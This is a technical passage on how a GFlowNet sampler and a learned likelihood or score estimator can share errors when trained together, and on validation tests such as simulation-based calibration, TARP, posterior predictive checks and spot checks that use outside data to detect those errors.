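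Minimizing squared error on the likelihood itself works badly when likelihoods are tiny. If a coin is fair, the correct theory gives any particular sequence of 1,000 flips a probability of about 10<sup>−301</sup>. A network that always answered zero would have almost no squared error, but the ratios between theories, which determine the posterior, would be meaningless. Predicting the logarithm solves this problem but brings back the noise effect, so the network learns 3 instead of 5.

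Jain and colleagues also describe a GFlowNet loss that avoids both problems. One network samples hidden details h in proportion to their contribution to the sum, and another estimates the sum. Each training equation involves a specific h, whose contribution can be calculated exactly, so there is no noise to average. The likelihood estimator is then a second GFlowNet whose total flow is the likelihood.

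This second GFlowNet can fail in the same ways as the first. If it never visits the pattern of skipped doses that best explains the trial, its total flow settles too low, just as Z settled at 6 instead of 10 when the sampler lost {C, D}. The main sampler would then reproduce the underestimated likelihood with a residual of zero.

### Learned scores on unfamiliar inputs

A network's error also depends on how complicated the score is. Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks to predict log-scores directly for the small graphs described earlier, whose nodes come in two colors. The error on held-out graphs was lowest when the score depended only on the number of nodes of each color. It was higher when the score depended on whether nodes had an even number of neighbors of the opposite color, and highest when it depended on groups of four connected nodes with at least three of the same color. Network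 size had a larger effect than the choice of score. Scientific likelihoods are presumably harder to predict than any of these scores, though they could also have more regular structure for a network to learn.

Molecule design provides the best evidence of what happens when a GFlowNet relies on a learned score. The scoring network that many GFlowNet papers reuse comes from *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) and was trained on 300,000 docking results. Its mean squared error on test molecules was 0.6, so its typical error was about 0.8 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 10. Only 233 of the training examples scored above 8, so the network had the least data on the high-scoring molecules that the sampler favors.

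GFlowNet papers often raise this score to a power so that the sampler draws the best molecules more often, but this multiplies the error in the log score by the same power. If the network predicts 7.8 for a molecule whose true score is 7, the error is 11%, but with an exponent of 10 the sampler draws that molecule almost three times too often. An exponent of 10 has the same effect as repeating the same error in the log-likelihood of each of ten observations.

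Chen and colleagues measured how much worse a GFlowNet performs when a less accurate network replaces this one. They treated the original network as the source of correct scores, or oracle, and trained a second network, the proxy, on 1,500 recorded trajectories. They then trained one GFlowNet on the oracle and another on the proxy, drew 5,000 molecules from each, and averaged the scores of the best ones. The table also includes their own method, which trains only on the recorded scores, without a proxy.

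| Source of scores in training | Mean of top 10 | Mean of top 100 | Mean of top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 7.718 | 7.408 | 6.801 |
| Proxy | 7.625 | 7.281 | 6.636 |
| Recorded scores only | 7.733 | 7.450 | 6.810 |

The proxy reduced the top-k averages by 1% to 2.5%. This is a modest loss for drug discovery, but these averages give little information about the error in a posterior. The comparison also leaves out any errors in the oracle.

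Chen and colleagues' method uses recorded trajectories to learn which construction steps to keep, removes the rest, and builds training trajectories backward from molecules with known scores. This keeps proxy errors out of the sampler's training. However, removing steps can make some molecules unreachable, including good candidates. Chen and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the original target equals the unreachable molecules' share of the total score.

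Another option is to stop using a learned score. *RGFN* (2024) warns that proxies may fail when a GFlowNet generates molecules unlike their training data, so it runs a fast docking program on graphics processors during training. This removes the proxy's error but not the docking program's. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) notes that such docking scores may correlate poorly, or not at all, with how strongly molecules bind. More accurate simulations are too slow to score the 100,000 to 300,000 molecules that GFlowNet studies typically generate.

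Engineers can also keep the sampler close to inputs that resemble the proxy's training data. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) reports that proxies for biological sequences often give highly unreliable scores outside that data. Its method hides parts of known sequences and has the GFlowNet fill them in, so that training stays where the scores are more reliable. For a sampler of theories, staying close to known data conflicts with the methods described earlier for finding missing theories, which make the sampler explore unfamiliar regions, where the estimator is probably least accurate.

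A proxy that estimates its own uncertainty can make this conflict easier to manage. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) obtained more diverse and novel candidates when the score accounted for the proxy's uncertainty. But it chose sequences for laboratory tests, where an uncertain candidate can be worth testing because the result improves the proxy. If the scores of uncertain theories were raised in the same way, the sampler's target would no longer be a posterior.

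*GFlowPO* (2026) is closer to the case of theories in natural language. Its GFlowNet generates prompts for a language model, and the original score was a prior times the likelihood of the training answers given the prompt. On most tasks, this likelihood correlated only weakly with accuracy on new questions. The likelihoods may still have been calculated correctly, because a prompt can make the training answers probable without helping on other questions. The final version replaces the likelihood with the number of training questions answered correctly. This may be a better guide to useful prompts, but the score is no longer a prior times a likelihood, so even a perfectly balanced sampler would not draw from a Bayesian posterior.

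## How the two components come to share errors

If the estimator is fixed, as in the previous section, errors can pass only from the estimator to the sampler. If the two networks are trained together, errors can also pass the other way. The networks may then adjust to each other until they agree without being right, which is known as co-adaptation. Networks trained separately can also share errors, for example if they learned from the same data.

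### How both networks lose the same theories

Suppose a slow simulation can calculate a theory's correct score, but there is only enough computing power to run it on a few theories. One round of joint training then has three steps:

1. The sampler draws a batch of theories.
2. Engineers run the simulation on this batch, and the estimator trains on the results.
3. The estimator supplies new scores, and the sampler trains on them until it balances.

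This procedure corrects overestimates much faster than underestimates. The sampler often draws an overestimated theory, so the simulation soon exposes the error. It rarely draws an underestimated one, so that error can last.

Suppose the estimator in the running example is right about A and B but scores C and D too low, both by the same factor. Let b be the logarithm of that factor, and p the share of the sampler's draws that reach C or D. In each round, the simulation results shrink b by the fraction p. Training on A and B also disturbs what the network has learned about C and D, and lowers their scores by 10%. Together,

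$$b_{\text{new}}=(1-p)\,b+\log 0.9,\qquad p=\frac{4e^{b}}{6+4e^{b}}$$

If C and D start at half their correct scores, 25% of draws reach them. The corrections outweigh the losses, and the scores settle at about 72% of their correct values. If C and D start at a hundredth of their correct scores, only 0.7% of draws reach them, and the losses win. (The tipping point is at about 1/17.) After about 90 rounds, their scores are a millionth of what they should be:

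| Theory | Correct score | Estimated score | Exact posterior | Sampler | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.000003 | 0.3 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0 |

The total variation distance from the exact posterior is 0.4, the same as when the sampler alone lost this branch. In that case, a single backward trajectory from C revealed the loss with a residual of −13.4, because the estimator still gave C a score of 3. Here the same trajectory has a residual of zero, because the residual measures the difference between the errors a and b, and both have fallen by the same amount.

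The 10% loss per round is an assumption. Without it, the corrections would slowly restore C and D. Training on A and B could even improve the scores of C and D if the four theories have enough in common.

### Learning the scores from real examples

Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, trained a GFlowNet together with the network that scores its output. The objects were images and other strings of bits rather than theories. The scoring network was an energy-based model, which gives each object x an energy E(x) and a score R(x) = e<sup>−E(x)</sup>. It learned from real examples by changing its parameters in the direction

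$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\left[\nabla\log R(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\nabla\log R(x)\right]$$

The first term raises the scores of real examples, and the second lowers the scores of objects the sampler draws. This is the correct gradient for fitting the data only if the sampler exactly matches the current scores. If the model gives a high score to unrealistic objects that the sampler never draws, the second term can't lower that score. The result is a spurious mode, a problem that also occurs when MCMC supplies the objects.

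A real mode is better protected than C and D were, because real examples keep raising its score. In some of the experiments, half of the sampler's training trajectories also ran backward from real examples. A system that infers scientific theories lacks this protection, because nobody has a dataset of theories in their correct posterior proportions.

In one experiment, Zhang, Malkin and colleagues tested joint training on Ising models, for which the correct scores were known. An Ising model is a grid of spins that point up or down, with a matrix that specifies how strongly each pair tends to align. The researchers generated 2,000 samples from each of several models, trained both networks on them, and compared the learned matrix with the true one. On 10 × 10 grids, joint training was more accurate than two MCMC-based methods when interactions were weak and about equally accurate when they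 were strong.

At the strongest setting, all three methods did about as well as a matrix of zeros. Each spin interacts with 4 of the 100 spins at a strength of 0.5, so a matrix of zeros has a root-mean-square error of 0.5 × √0.04 = 0.1. The negative natural logarithm of 0.1 is 2.3, which is the published result for each method. The failure is therefore not specific to joint training, but a balance check would not have detected it, just as it would not detect other errors in the scores.

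*Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions* (2022) replaces the sampler's draws in the second term with short random walks that start from real examples, which keeps the sampler's errors out of that term. But short walks stay close to the real data, so a spurious mode further away can remain.

### Learning the scores from the sampler's own explanations

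Scientific inference is closer to the problem in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023), where the data don't include the correct explanations. The sampler builds a parse tree, which explains how a sentence is put together. A grammar scores the tree by the joint probability of the tree and the sentence, which is a prior times a likelihood. The grammar also learns from the trees that the sampler draws. This is a form of expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between inferring hidden explanations and improving the model that scores them.

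If the sampler stops drawing some kind of tree, the grammar no longer gets the examples that would preserve its rules for that kind of tree. In the simplest version of joint training, the grammar tended to collapse, leaving most of its symbols with almost no probability. To prevent this, Hu, Malkin and colleagues updated the grammar only when a moving average of the sampler's balance loss was below a threshold.

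The balance residual thus controls when the estimator can learn. The threshold only fell from 6 to 3 during training, and a squared residual of 3 means the two sides of the equation differ by a factor of almost 6. Even this loose control prevented the collapse, and lower thresholds gave similar final results. But the average loss can also be low when the sampler is missing a branch, so the sampler needs some other way to recover explanations it has stopped drawing.

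The wake-sleep algorithm, which dates from 1995, is one way the two networks can come to share errors. In the wake phase, the networks train on real data. In the sleep phase, the model draws an explanation from its own prior and generates artificial data from it. The sampler then learns to recover the explanation from the data, so it keeps training on every kind of explanation the prior includes. However, the artificial data may not resemble the real data, and they contain the model's errors.

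Hu, Malkin and colleagues measured what the sleep phase contributes with a fixed grammar and in joint training. The numbers below are average negative log-probabilities per word, so lower is better. The fixed-grammar column measures the sampler, and a perfect sampler would reach 5.65. The joint-training column measures the grammar the two networks learned together.

| Training method | Fixed grammar | Joint training |
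|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 5.97 | 5.70 |
| No sleep phase | 8.56 | 5.91 |
| Sleep phase only | 6.03 | 6.08 |

The sleep phase alone was almost enough when the grammar was fixed, but it gave a much worse grammar in joint training. The researchers suggest that a sampler needs exploration to keep up with changing scores. Ten steps of MCMC also helped in joint training, by moving the sampler's trees closer to the grammar's posterior before the grammar learned from them. Without these steps, the result worsened from 5.70 to 6.02.

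With all these safeguards, joint training worked well. The grammars in this experiment were simple enough for an exact algorithm to sample trees from the posterior. A grammar trained on those exact samples reached 5.74, and using a learned sampler instead did not make the result measurably worse.

In another version, a model trained on the shapes of human-labeled trees guided the sampler early in training, with its influence fading over 10,000 updates. The sampler and grammar nevertheless settled on trees that keep branching to the right. English mostly branches this way, so agreement with human analyses rose from 35 to 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. Anyone looking only at this score would have seen a clear improvement, although the sampler had lost most of its variety.

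The explanations the sampler supplies also affect how well the model learns. On images of handwritten digits, Hu, Malkin and colleagues trained the scoring network on explanations built by always taking the sampler's most probable next step. Training was faster than with random draws, but the model fit new images 1.3 to 2 nats worse.

### Models that bend towards their inference network

A variational autoencoder also trains two networks together. The decoder models how hidden variables produce the data, and the encoder proposes values of those variables for each data point. The encoder thus has roughly the sampler's role and the decoder roughly the estimator's. Training both networks maximizes the ELBO, the lower bound on log Z described earlier. Here Z is P(data):

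$$\text{ELBO}=\log P(\text{data})-\text{KL}(\text{encoder's distribution}\,\|\,\text{decoder's posterior})$$

The decoder can raise the ELBO by fitting the data better, or by changing its posterior into one that the encoder can easily represent. In the running example, suppose the sampler draws only A and B. The ELBO is then log 6 whether the estimator scores C and D correctly or at almost zero. With the correct scores, the ELBO is log 10 minus a KL divergence of 0.51. With scores near zero, the total drops to 6 and the KL divergence to zero, so the training objective doesn't penalize the lower total.

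Turner and Sahani (2011) studied this kind of bias in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, before variational autoencoders existed. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured it in autoencoders for images in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They trained some models with a simple encoder distribution, in which the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and others with a flexible one. For each image, they then searched for the simple distribution closest to the decoder's posterior. The KL divergence between that distribution and the posterior measures how far the posterior is from being simple.

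| Images | Distance from simple, simple encoder | Distance from simple, flexible encoder | Log-likelihood, simple encoder | Log-likelihood, flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.4 | 24.6 | −89.8 | −88.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.1 | 35.1 | −97.5 | −97.4 |
| CIFAR (photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | 14.8 | 41.1 | −816.9 | −820.6 |

Decoders trained with a simple encoder had much simpler posteriors. On Fashion-MNIST, both decoders fit the training images almost equally well, so comparing their fit would not have revealed the difference. Decoders with more layers also had posteriors closer to the simple family, which suggests that a more powerful estimator can adapt to its sampler more easily.

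The size of the effect depends heavily on the training schedule. Cremer and colleagues trained the models in the table with an entropy term that they introduced gradually. Without this schedule, the distance for the flexible encoder on MNIST was 2.7 instead of 24.6.

These results are relevant to balance conditions because an autoencoder with several layers of hidden variables is a kind of GFlowNet, as *Unifying Generative Models with GFlowNets and Beyond* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows. The decoder is the forward policy and the encoder is the backward policy, though the finished objects are data rather than theories. Maximizing the ELBO has the same optimum as minimizing a KL version of trajectory balance.

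*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that restricting the encoder can prevent both networks from overfitting. This may be useful when the goal is to model new images, but it is less suitable when the goal is a posterior over theories, because a theory could gain probability merely by being easy for the sampler to represent.

### One network for both jobs

The sampler and the estimator can also use the same parameters. *Consistent Amortized Clustering via Generative Flow Networks* (Chelly, Uziel and colleagues, 2025) does this for clustering, where the sampler assigns data points to groups one at a time. A single energy function provides the flow through each partial clustering, the probabilities of the next assignment, and the final score.

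The flow into a finished clustering therefore equals its score by construction. This leaves only flow matching to test. For the four theories, this means checking that 10 = 6 + 4, 6 = 4 + 2 and 4 = 3 + 1.

If the shared network's score for D drops from 1 to 0.5, the last equation fails, because the branch {C, D} still has a flow of 4 but its theories' scores add up to 3.5. Training could repair this by restoring D's score, or by lowering the branch's flow to 3.5 and Z to 9.5. The second repair also brings every residual to zero, so the check can detect the error only while D's score is inconsistent with the rest of the network.

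Chelly and colleagues report the sum of squared residuals over a whole construction, averaged over many test sets. In tests with a varying number of clusters, this average was 41.1 both for points drawn from Gaussian distributions and for images of clothing. They also measured agreement with the true clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The index was 0.91 for the points but only 0.51 for the images. The average residuals did not reflect that the images are harder to cluster.

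The shared design still has advantages. On handwritten digits, it scored 0.74 on the same index, compared with 0.64 for an earlier network that used a similar energy function but no balance loss. Its results also depended less on the order of the data points. However, training used examples with known clusters to keep the scores correct, which the balance loss could not have done alone.

### Errors with a common origin

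Two separate networks can neglect the same theories from the start. For example, if both learned from the same scientific literature, the sampler may rarely propose a theory that few papers discuss, and the estimator may underrate it.

The share of good theories that both networks neglect depends heavily on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each network initially neglects 10% of the good theories. If their errors are independent, both neglect the same 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. A backward trajectory may fail to reveal these shared omissions.

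The two networks can also share errors if both start from the same pretrained model. Engineers might train one copy of a language model to propose theories and another to estimate likelihoods. Training the sampler against the estimator's scores will change which theories it proposes, but mainly among those that the training trajectories reach. For other theories, the sampler's behavior still depends largely on the original model, whose misconceptions the estimator may share.

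A third source of shared errors is the language in which the networks express theories. A sampler limited to causal graphs without loops can't generate the theory that predators and prey affect each other's numbers, unless the graph has separate variables for different times. An estimator that accepts only graphs without loops can't score that theory either. No trajectory leads to the theory, so the consistency check has no residual to measure.

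The grammar experiments give an idea of how much a restricted language can worsen results. The original grammars were context-free, meaning that the rule for expanding a symbol can't depend on what surrounds it. The best exact training method reached 5.61 per word with these grammars. When Hu, Malkin and colleagues let each rule also depend on the symbol above it, joint training improved this to an estimated 5.46 or lower. Better sampling or scoring of context-free trees would not have shown that a wider language was needed.

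### What separation prevents and what it costs

Many joint training methods alternate between the networks, keeping one fixed while the other trains. This gives each network a stable target, but the feedback loop remains because the estimator still learns from whatever the sampler draws. Energy-based GFlowNets and GFlowNet-EM both alternate, yet the grammar in GFlowNet-EM still collapsed when there was no loss threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe a sampler that takes the energy function's parameters as an input, so one network could sample for many versions of the estimator. This would help the sampler keep up with changes in the estimator, but the estimator could still lack examples of theories the sampler rarely or never draws.

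Freezing the estimator before the sampler starts training breaks the loop, because the sampler's samples can no longer change the scores. Freezing it after joint training would not recover what both networks have already lost. However, a frozen estimator can't learn from the theories that the sampler finds.

That disadvantage can be large. In the previous section's example with 10,000 equally good theories, the estimator overestimated 100 of them, and the sampler drew those 100 about half the time. If engineers can simulate only 1,000 theories, a batch from the sampler would include about 500 draws of overestimated theories, while a random selection would include about 10. The best argument for joint training is that the sampler directs simulations to the theories that currently most influence the posterior.

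Engineers can keep much of this benefit by adding theories from other sources to the estimator's training. In the model of C and D above, suppose 10% of each batch comes from other sources and is spread evenly over the four theories. C and D then always make up at least 5% of the batch, and their scores recover to about 74% of the correct values even if they start at a millionth. However, this method uses some simulations on theories that turn out to be poor, and it fails if the other sources omit C and D.

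Training the networks on separate data prevents a chance pattern in one dataset from misleading both. If engineers split one dataset in half, each network has less to learn from, and its random errors typically grow by about 40%. Splitting also doesn't remove a bias that affects both halves, such as the exclusion of elderly patients from every drug trial in the dataset. Using two different pretrained models costs more, and the models may still have learned from much of the same text.

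When engineers train the networks together, they can record the estimator's scores for a fixed list of theories after every round. In the example, the score of C falls from 0.03 to 0.000003, even though no simulation of C returned a value below 3. If C is on the list, the record shows this drop while every residual stays at zero.

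## Tests that bring in outside data

Two learned networks can agree perfectly while ignoring the data. In the simplest case, the sampler draws every theory as often as the prior implies, and the estimator gives the data the same likelihood under every theory. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. They train networks that output posterior probabilities directly, using the variance of log-ratios described earlier as a consistency loss. This loss is zero for the pair above. But they prove that if the correct likelihood replaces the estimator's, only the exact posterior minimizes the loss.

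To find errors that both networks share, a test therefore needs information that neither network produced.

| Test | What comes from outside | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | New observations | The sampler's forecasts with the world |
| Posterior predictive check | Real data | Data generated from sampled theories with the world |
| Simulation-based calibration, TARP | A correct simulator | The sampler with the exact posterior |
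| Planted problems | Small worlds with computable likelihoods | The sampler with the estimator's posterior, and the estimator's posterior with the exact one |
| Spot checks | Exact likelihoods for some theories | The estimator's posterior with the exact posterior |

A "correct" simulator here generates data with the probabilities that each theory really implies. The theories themselves may still be wrong about the world.

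### Forecasts of new observations

The most direct test is to predict observations that neither network has seen. If the sampler draws theories x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, the forecast for a new observation y is the average of their predictions:

$$P(y\mid\text{data})\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(y\mid x_i)$$

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Its long-run average is highest for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. If the estimator supplies P(y | x), its probabilities for all possible outcomes must add to 1. Otherwise, an estimator that gave every outcome a probability of 0.9 would score well whatever happened.

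The score reflects all three gaps, so a bad score doesn't show which gap is responsible, and a good score can be luck. In the example where the estimator makes D six times too improbable, the exact posterior gives D 40%, but the sampler draws it only 10% of the time. Suppose D predicts a positive result in the next experiment with probability 0.9, and the other theories predict it with probability 0.5. The exact posterior then forecasts 0.66 and the sampler 0.54. The exact posterior's expected score is 0.15 higher than the sampler's if D is true and 0.05 lower if another theory is true, which has a probability of 60% under the exact posterior. On average, its score is only 0.03 higher, so evaluators need many separate problems to detect the difference.

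Even unlimited new data can fail to separate two theories if the data are all of the same kind. Suppose one theory holds that a drug causes nausea in 10% of patients at any dose. Another predicts 10% up to 50 mg and 60% above that. No patient so far has taken more than 50 mg, including the patients held out for the test. If the sampler draws the second theory with probability q, its forecasts are

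| q | Forecast at 50 mg | Average score at 50 mg | Forecast at 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | −0.325 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 10% | −0.325 | 15% |
| 0 | 10% | −0.325 | 10% |

A pair of networks that has dropped the second theory entirely gets the same score as the exact posterior. Only data from patients on higher doses could reveal the loss. For the same reason, held-out observations of X and Y from the earlier example can't show whether a sampler has dropped "Y causes X".

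Deleu and colleagues found that, with 20 variables, the graphs their sampler drew predicted held-out data about as well as the graph that generated the data. This is good evidence that the sampled graphs forecast well, but much weaker evidence that the sampler draws them in the right proportions.

### Generating data to compare with the real data

A posterior predictive check draws theories from the sampler, generates an artificial dataset from each, and compares the artificial datasets with the real data on a chosen statistic. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

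The choice of statistic determines what the check can find. Suppose every sampled theory treats rain as independent from day to day, with a constant probability, and the data are ten wet days followed by ten dry ones. The theories will put the chance of rain near 50%, so their artificial datasets will also contain about ten wet days, and a check that counts wet days will pass. Counting changes between wet and dry would reveal the problem, because the real data contain only one change, and 20 independent days with a 50% chance of rain produce at most one about 4 times in 100,000.

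The number of wet days is a poor statistic because the theories were chosen to fit it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) calls this "double use of the data" and proposes comparing the artificial data with real data not used in the inference. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) says the ordinary check raises too few alarms for the same reason. With separate data, a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time under standard conditions, according to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026). However, setting data aside leaves less for the inference, which *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) warns may make it harder to detect a wrong model.

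If the theories can't generate data themselves, the estimator may have to generate it. The check still brings in outside information, because it compares the generated data with real data. Like held-out prediction, it tests the whole chain from sampler to world but doesn't show where a fault lies. It is also weak evidence about proportions, because the sampler that has lost {C, D} passes if A and B generate realistic data on their own.

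### Recovering theories from simulated data

Nobody knows the true theory behind real data, but an evaluator can choose a theory and simulate data from it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn this into a test (SBC for short):

1. Draw a theory from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Give the dataset to the sampler and draw L theories.
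3. Choose a numerical feature, such as the number of arrows in a causal graph, and count how many of the L theories have a lower value than the true one. This count is the true theory's rank.
4. Repeat with many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler draws from the exact posterior, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely, because the true theory is also a draw from that posterior. A histogram with peaks at both ends means that the sampler's theories are too similar to each other, so the truth often lies outside their range. A peak in the middle means the theories are too spread out, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. Many graphs have the same number of arrows, so evaluators should break ties at random, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*.

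Whether this test can find estimator errors depends on what simulates the data. Suppose the prior probability that a drug works is 50%. A trial comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.4 if it doesn't, but the estimator uses 0.1 instead of 0.4. The sampler matches the estimator perfectly.

| Trial result | Sampler draws "works" | "Works" is true, estimator simulates | "Works" is true, correct simulator |
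|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89% | 89% | 67% |
| Negative | 18% | 18% | 25% |

When the estimator simulates the trials, the true theories follow the estimator's posterior. The test then measures only the gap between the sampler and that posterior, as the balance residual does, so the sampler passes. With the correct simulator, the test measures the gap between the sampler and the exact posterior. The sampler draws "works" 61% of the time over all trials, although it is true in only half of them, so the ranks are uneven. A failure doesn't show which network is at fault, but evaluators can test the estimator separately by ranking the simulated data among data drawn from the learned likelihood. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) does this with 1,000 simulated pairs per task.

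A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior passes SBC for every feature that depends only on the theory. Modrák and colleagues solve this by using the likelihood of the data as the feature. In their experiments, this test took only a handful of simulations to detect a posterior equal to the prior, and about 20 to detect one that ignored one of three data points. When the posterior ignored one of 20 data points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. An exact sampler produces uniform ranks for any feature, so a flawed estimate of the likelihood won't cause false alarms, though it may make the test less sensitive.

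Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, replace the feature with a distance. Their test, TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), picks a reference point for each simulated dataset and calculates the fraction of sampled theories that are closer to it than the true theory is. If the sampler is exact, this fraction is uniformly distributed. They also prove that if the fraction is uniformly distributed for every way of choosing reference points from the data, the sampler is exact. The proof assumes continuous parameters, so it doesn't directly cover causal graphs, where the distance might be the number of arrows that differ. TARP needs only samples, and the group used it on reconstructions of galaxy images with 256 parameters.

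The reference points should depend on the data. When Lemos and colleagues tested a sampler that simply drew from the prior, it passed with reference points chosen at random and failed with points placed near the first observation. For causal graphs, the reference could be a graph that a quick search finds for each dataset.

Both tests require the sampler to accept any dataset as input. DAG-GFlowNet trains on one dataset, so engineers would have to train a new sampler for each simulated dataset. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out that the tests then evaluate the training procedure rather than the particular sampler someone wants to use.

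The tests also average over the whole prior, whereas users care about one real dataset. Opposite errors on different datasets can cancel, and a serious error on a few datasets can disappear in the average. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore draw the true theories from the posterior for the real data, simulate additional data from them, and run the inference on the real and simulated data together. They tried two mathematically equivalent ways of programming a model with 50 groups. Ordinary SBC detected no problem with either in 500 simulations, but posterior SBC showed that each failed on a different dataset.

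This version can't detect that a sampler is missing theories. If the sampler never draws C or D, neither is ever selected as the true theory, and the sampler's draws of A and B can be a perfect Bayesian update for a prior that excludes the other two. The sampler can therefore stay consistent as data are added, which Säilynoja and colleagues consider very unlikely for a biased method. Ordinary SBC can detect the omission because it selects true theories from the full prior.

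### Small worlds with known answers

Planted problems are artificial worlds in which engineers choose the true theory and can compute every theory's likelihood. If the world is also small enough to enumerate all theories, they can separately measure the total variation distance between the sampler and the estimator's posterior, and between the estimator's posterior and the exact one. Recovering the planted theory is a poorer test. Talts and colleagues warn that in a single simulation, a correct posterior may miss the truth by chance, while one that is far too wide may include it.

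The main doubt is whether results from small worlds carry over to large ones. Talts and colleagues note that models with known answers usually differ in structure from the models people want to use. The amount of data also matters. The small bias per observation described earlier hardly shifts the posterior after ten observations but dominates it after 1,000.

A sampler can also fail when the data shift, even if the size of the problem stays the same. Mishra and colleagues trained a network on a problem with ten unknown numbers and a known posterior. The network was accurate on data like its training data, which centered on zero. When they moved the center to 2 (twice the prior's standard deviation) or more, the network's posterior collapsed to almost zero width.

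Planted problems are therefore better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. They are more informative if engineers build a series of increasingly large worlds, each with as many observations as the real problem, and measure how the errors grow. But even a steady trend can't show what happens with kinds of theory that only the large world contains.

### Spot checks with exact likelihoods

On a real problem, engineers may be able to compute a theory's exact likelihood, though slowly. They can then compare the logarithms of the exact and estimated likelihoods for a random sample of theories. A difference that is the same for every theory doesn't affect the posterior, so only the variation in the difference between theories measures the gap between the estimator's posterior and the exact one.

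If a fraction p of the selected theories has a serious error, the chance that n checks miss them all is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one,

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

For an error that affects 1% of the posterior, this gives 299 checks, or 459 for a 99% chance. These numbers assume that engineers draw theories from the exact posterior. In practice, they would usually draw from the sampler, which follows the estimated scores. The table shows the effect for theories with 1% of the exact posterior when the other scores are correct.

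| Estimated likelihood of the affected theories | Share of the sampler's draws | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 9.2% | 32 |
| 10 times too low | 0.10% | 2,968 |
| 1,000 times too low | 0.0010% | About 297,000 |

Spot checks on the sampler's draws therefore often find overestimated theories but usually miss those that both networks underestimate. Selecting theories uniformly doesn't solve this. If the affected 1% belongs to a single causal graph among the 29,281 with five variables, 299 uniform checks have only a 1% chance of including it. Adding theories from the literature or from separate searches, as in the audit described earlier, is better.

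If exact likelihoods are too slow to compute even for a few hundred theories, a second estimator can replace them. If the two estimators disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because they may share training data or a pretrained model.

*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) uses a quick test to decide which datasets need slower calculations. It accepts the network's posterior if a dataset resembles the training data, and otherwise tries importance sampling and then, if necessary, MCMC. Running MCMC on every dataset in its experiments would have taken about ten days of GPU time. However, some datasets that passed the test still had poor posteriors, so engineers should also check a random sample of those that pass.

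### When no theory is true

Even an exact posterior can be misleading if the sampler's language contains no true theory, a problem statisticians call misspecification. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the theory closest to the truth in KL divergence, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Its stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable, and more data generally doesn't help.

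Suppose a drug causes nausea in 50% of patients, but the only available theories predict 40% and 60%, with equal priors. If 516 of 1,000 patients have nausea, the odds in favor of the 60% theory are 1.5<sup>32</sup>, or about 430,000 to 1. If 484 do, the odds are the same in favor of the 40% theory. The theories are equally wrong, yet in 73% of such trials the exact posterior assigns one of them a probability above 99%. With 10,000 patients, this happens in 91% of trials.

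A sampler that reproduces this posterior has a balance residual of zero. It also passes SBC, TARP and every spot check, because the likelihoods are correct. But a posterior predictive check detects the problem, because the 60% theory generates about 600 cases per 1,000 patients and the data contain 516, more than five standard deviations fewer. Held-out prediction also detects it, though less clearly. The 60% forecast scores 0.02 lower per patient than a 50% forecast would.

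One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the posterior less certain. With a power of 0.01, the odds after 516 cases fall to 1.14 to 1 and the average forecast is 51%, close to the true rate. But if the true rate were 80%, no weighting of these two theories could produce a forecast above 60%, so getting closer would require adding another theory.

Misspecification causes a second problem for trained networks, because real data then look unlike their training data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) contrasts this with MCMC, which still returns the posterior of the assumed model if it converges. A network's answer can differ from that posterior, so it may be wrong about what the theories imply as well as about the world. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a rare Category 5 storm, for which a network might confidently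 infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge.

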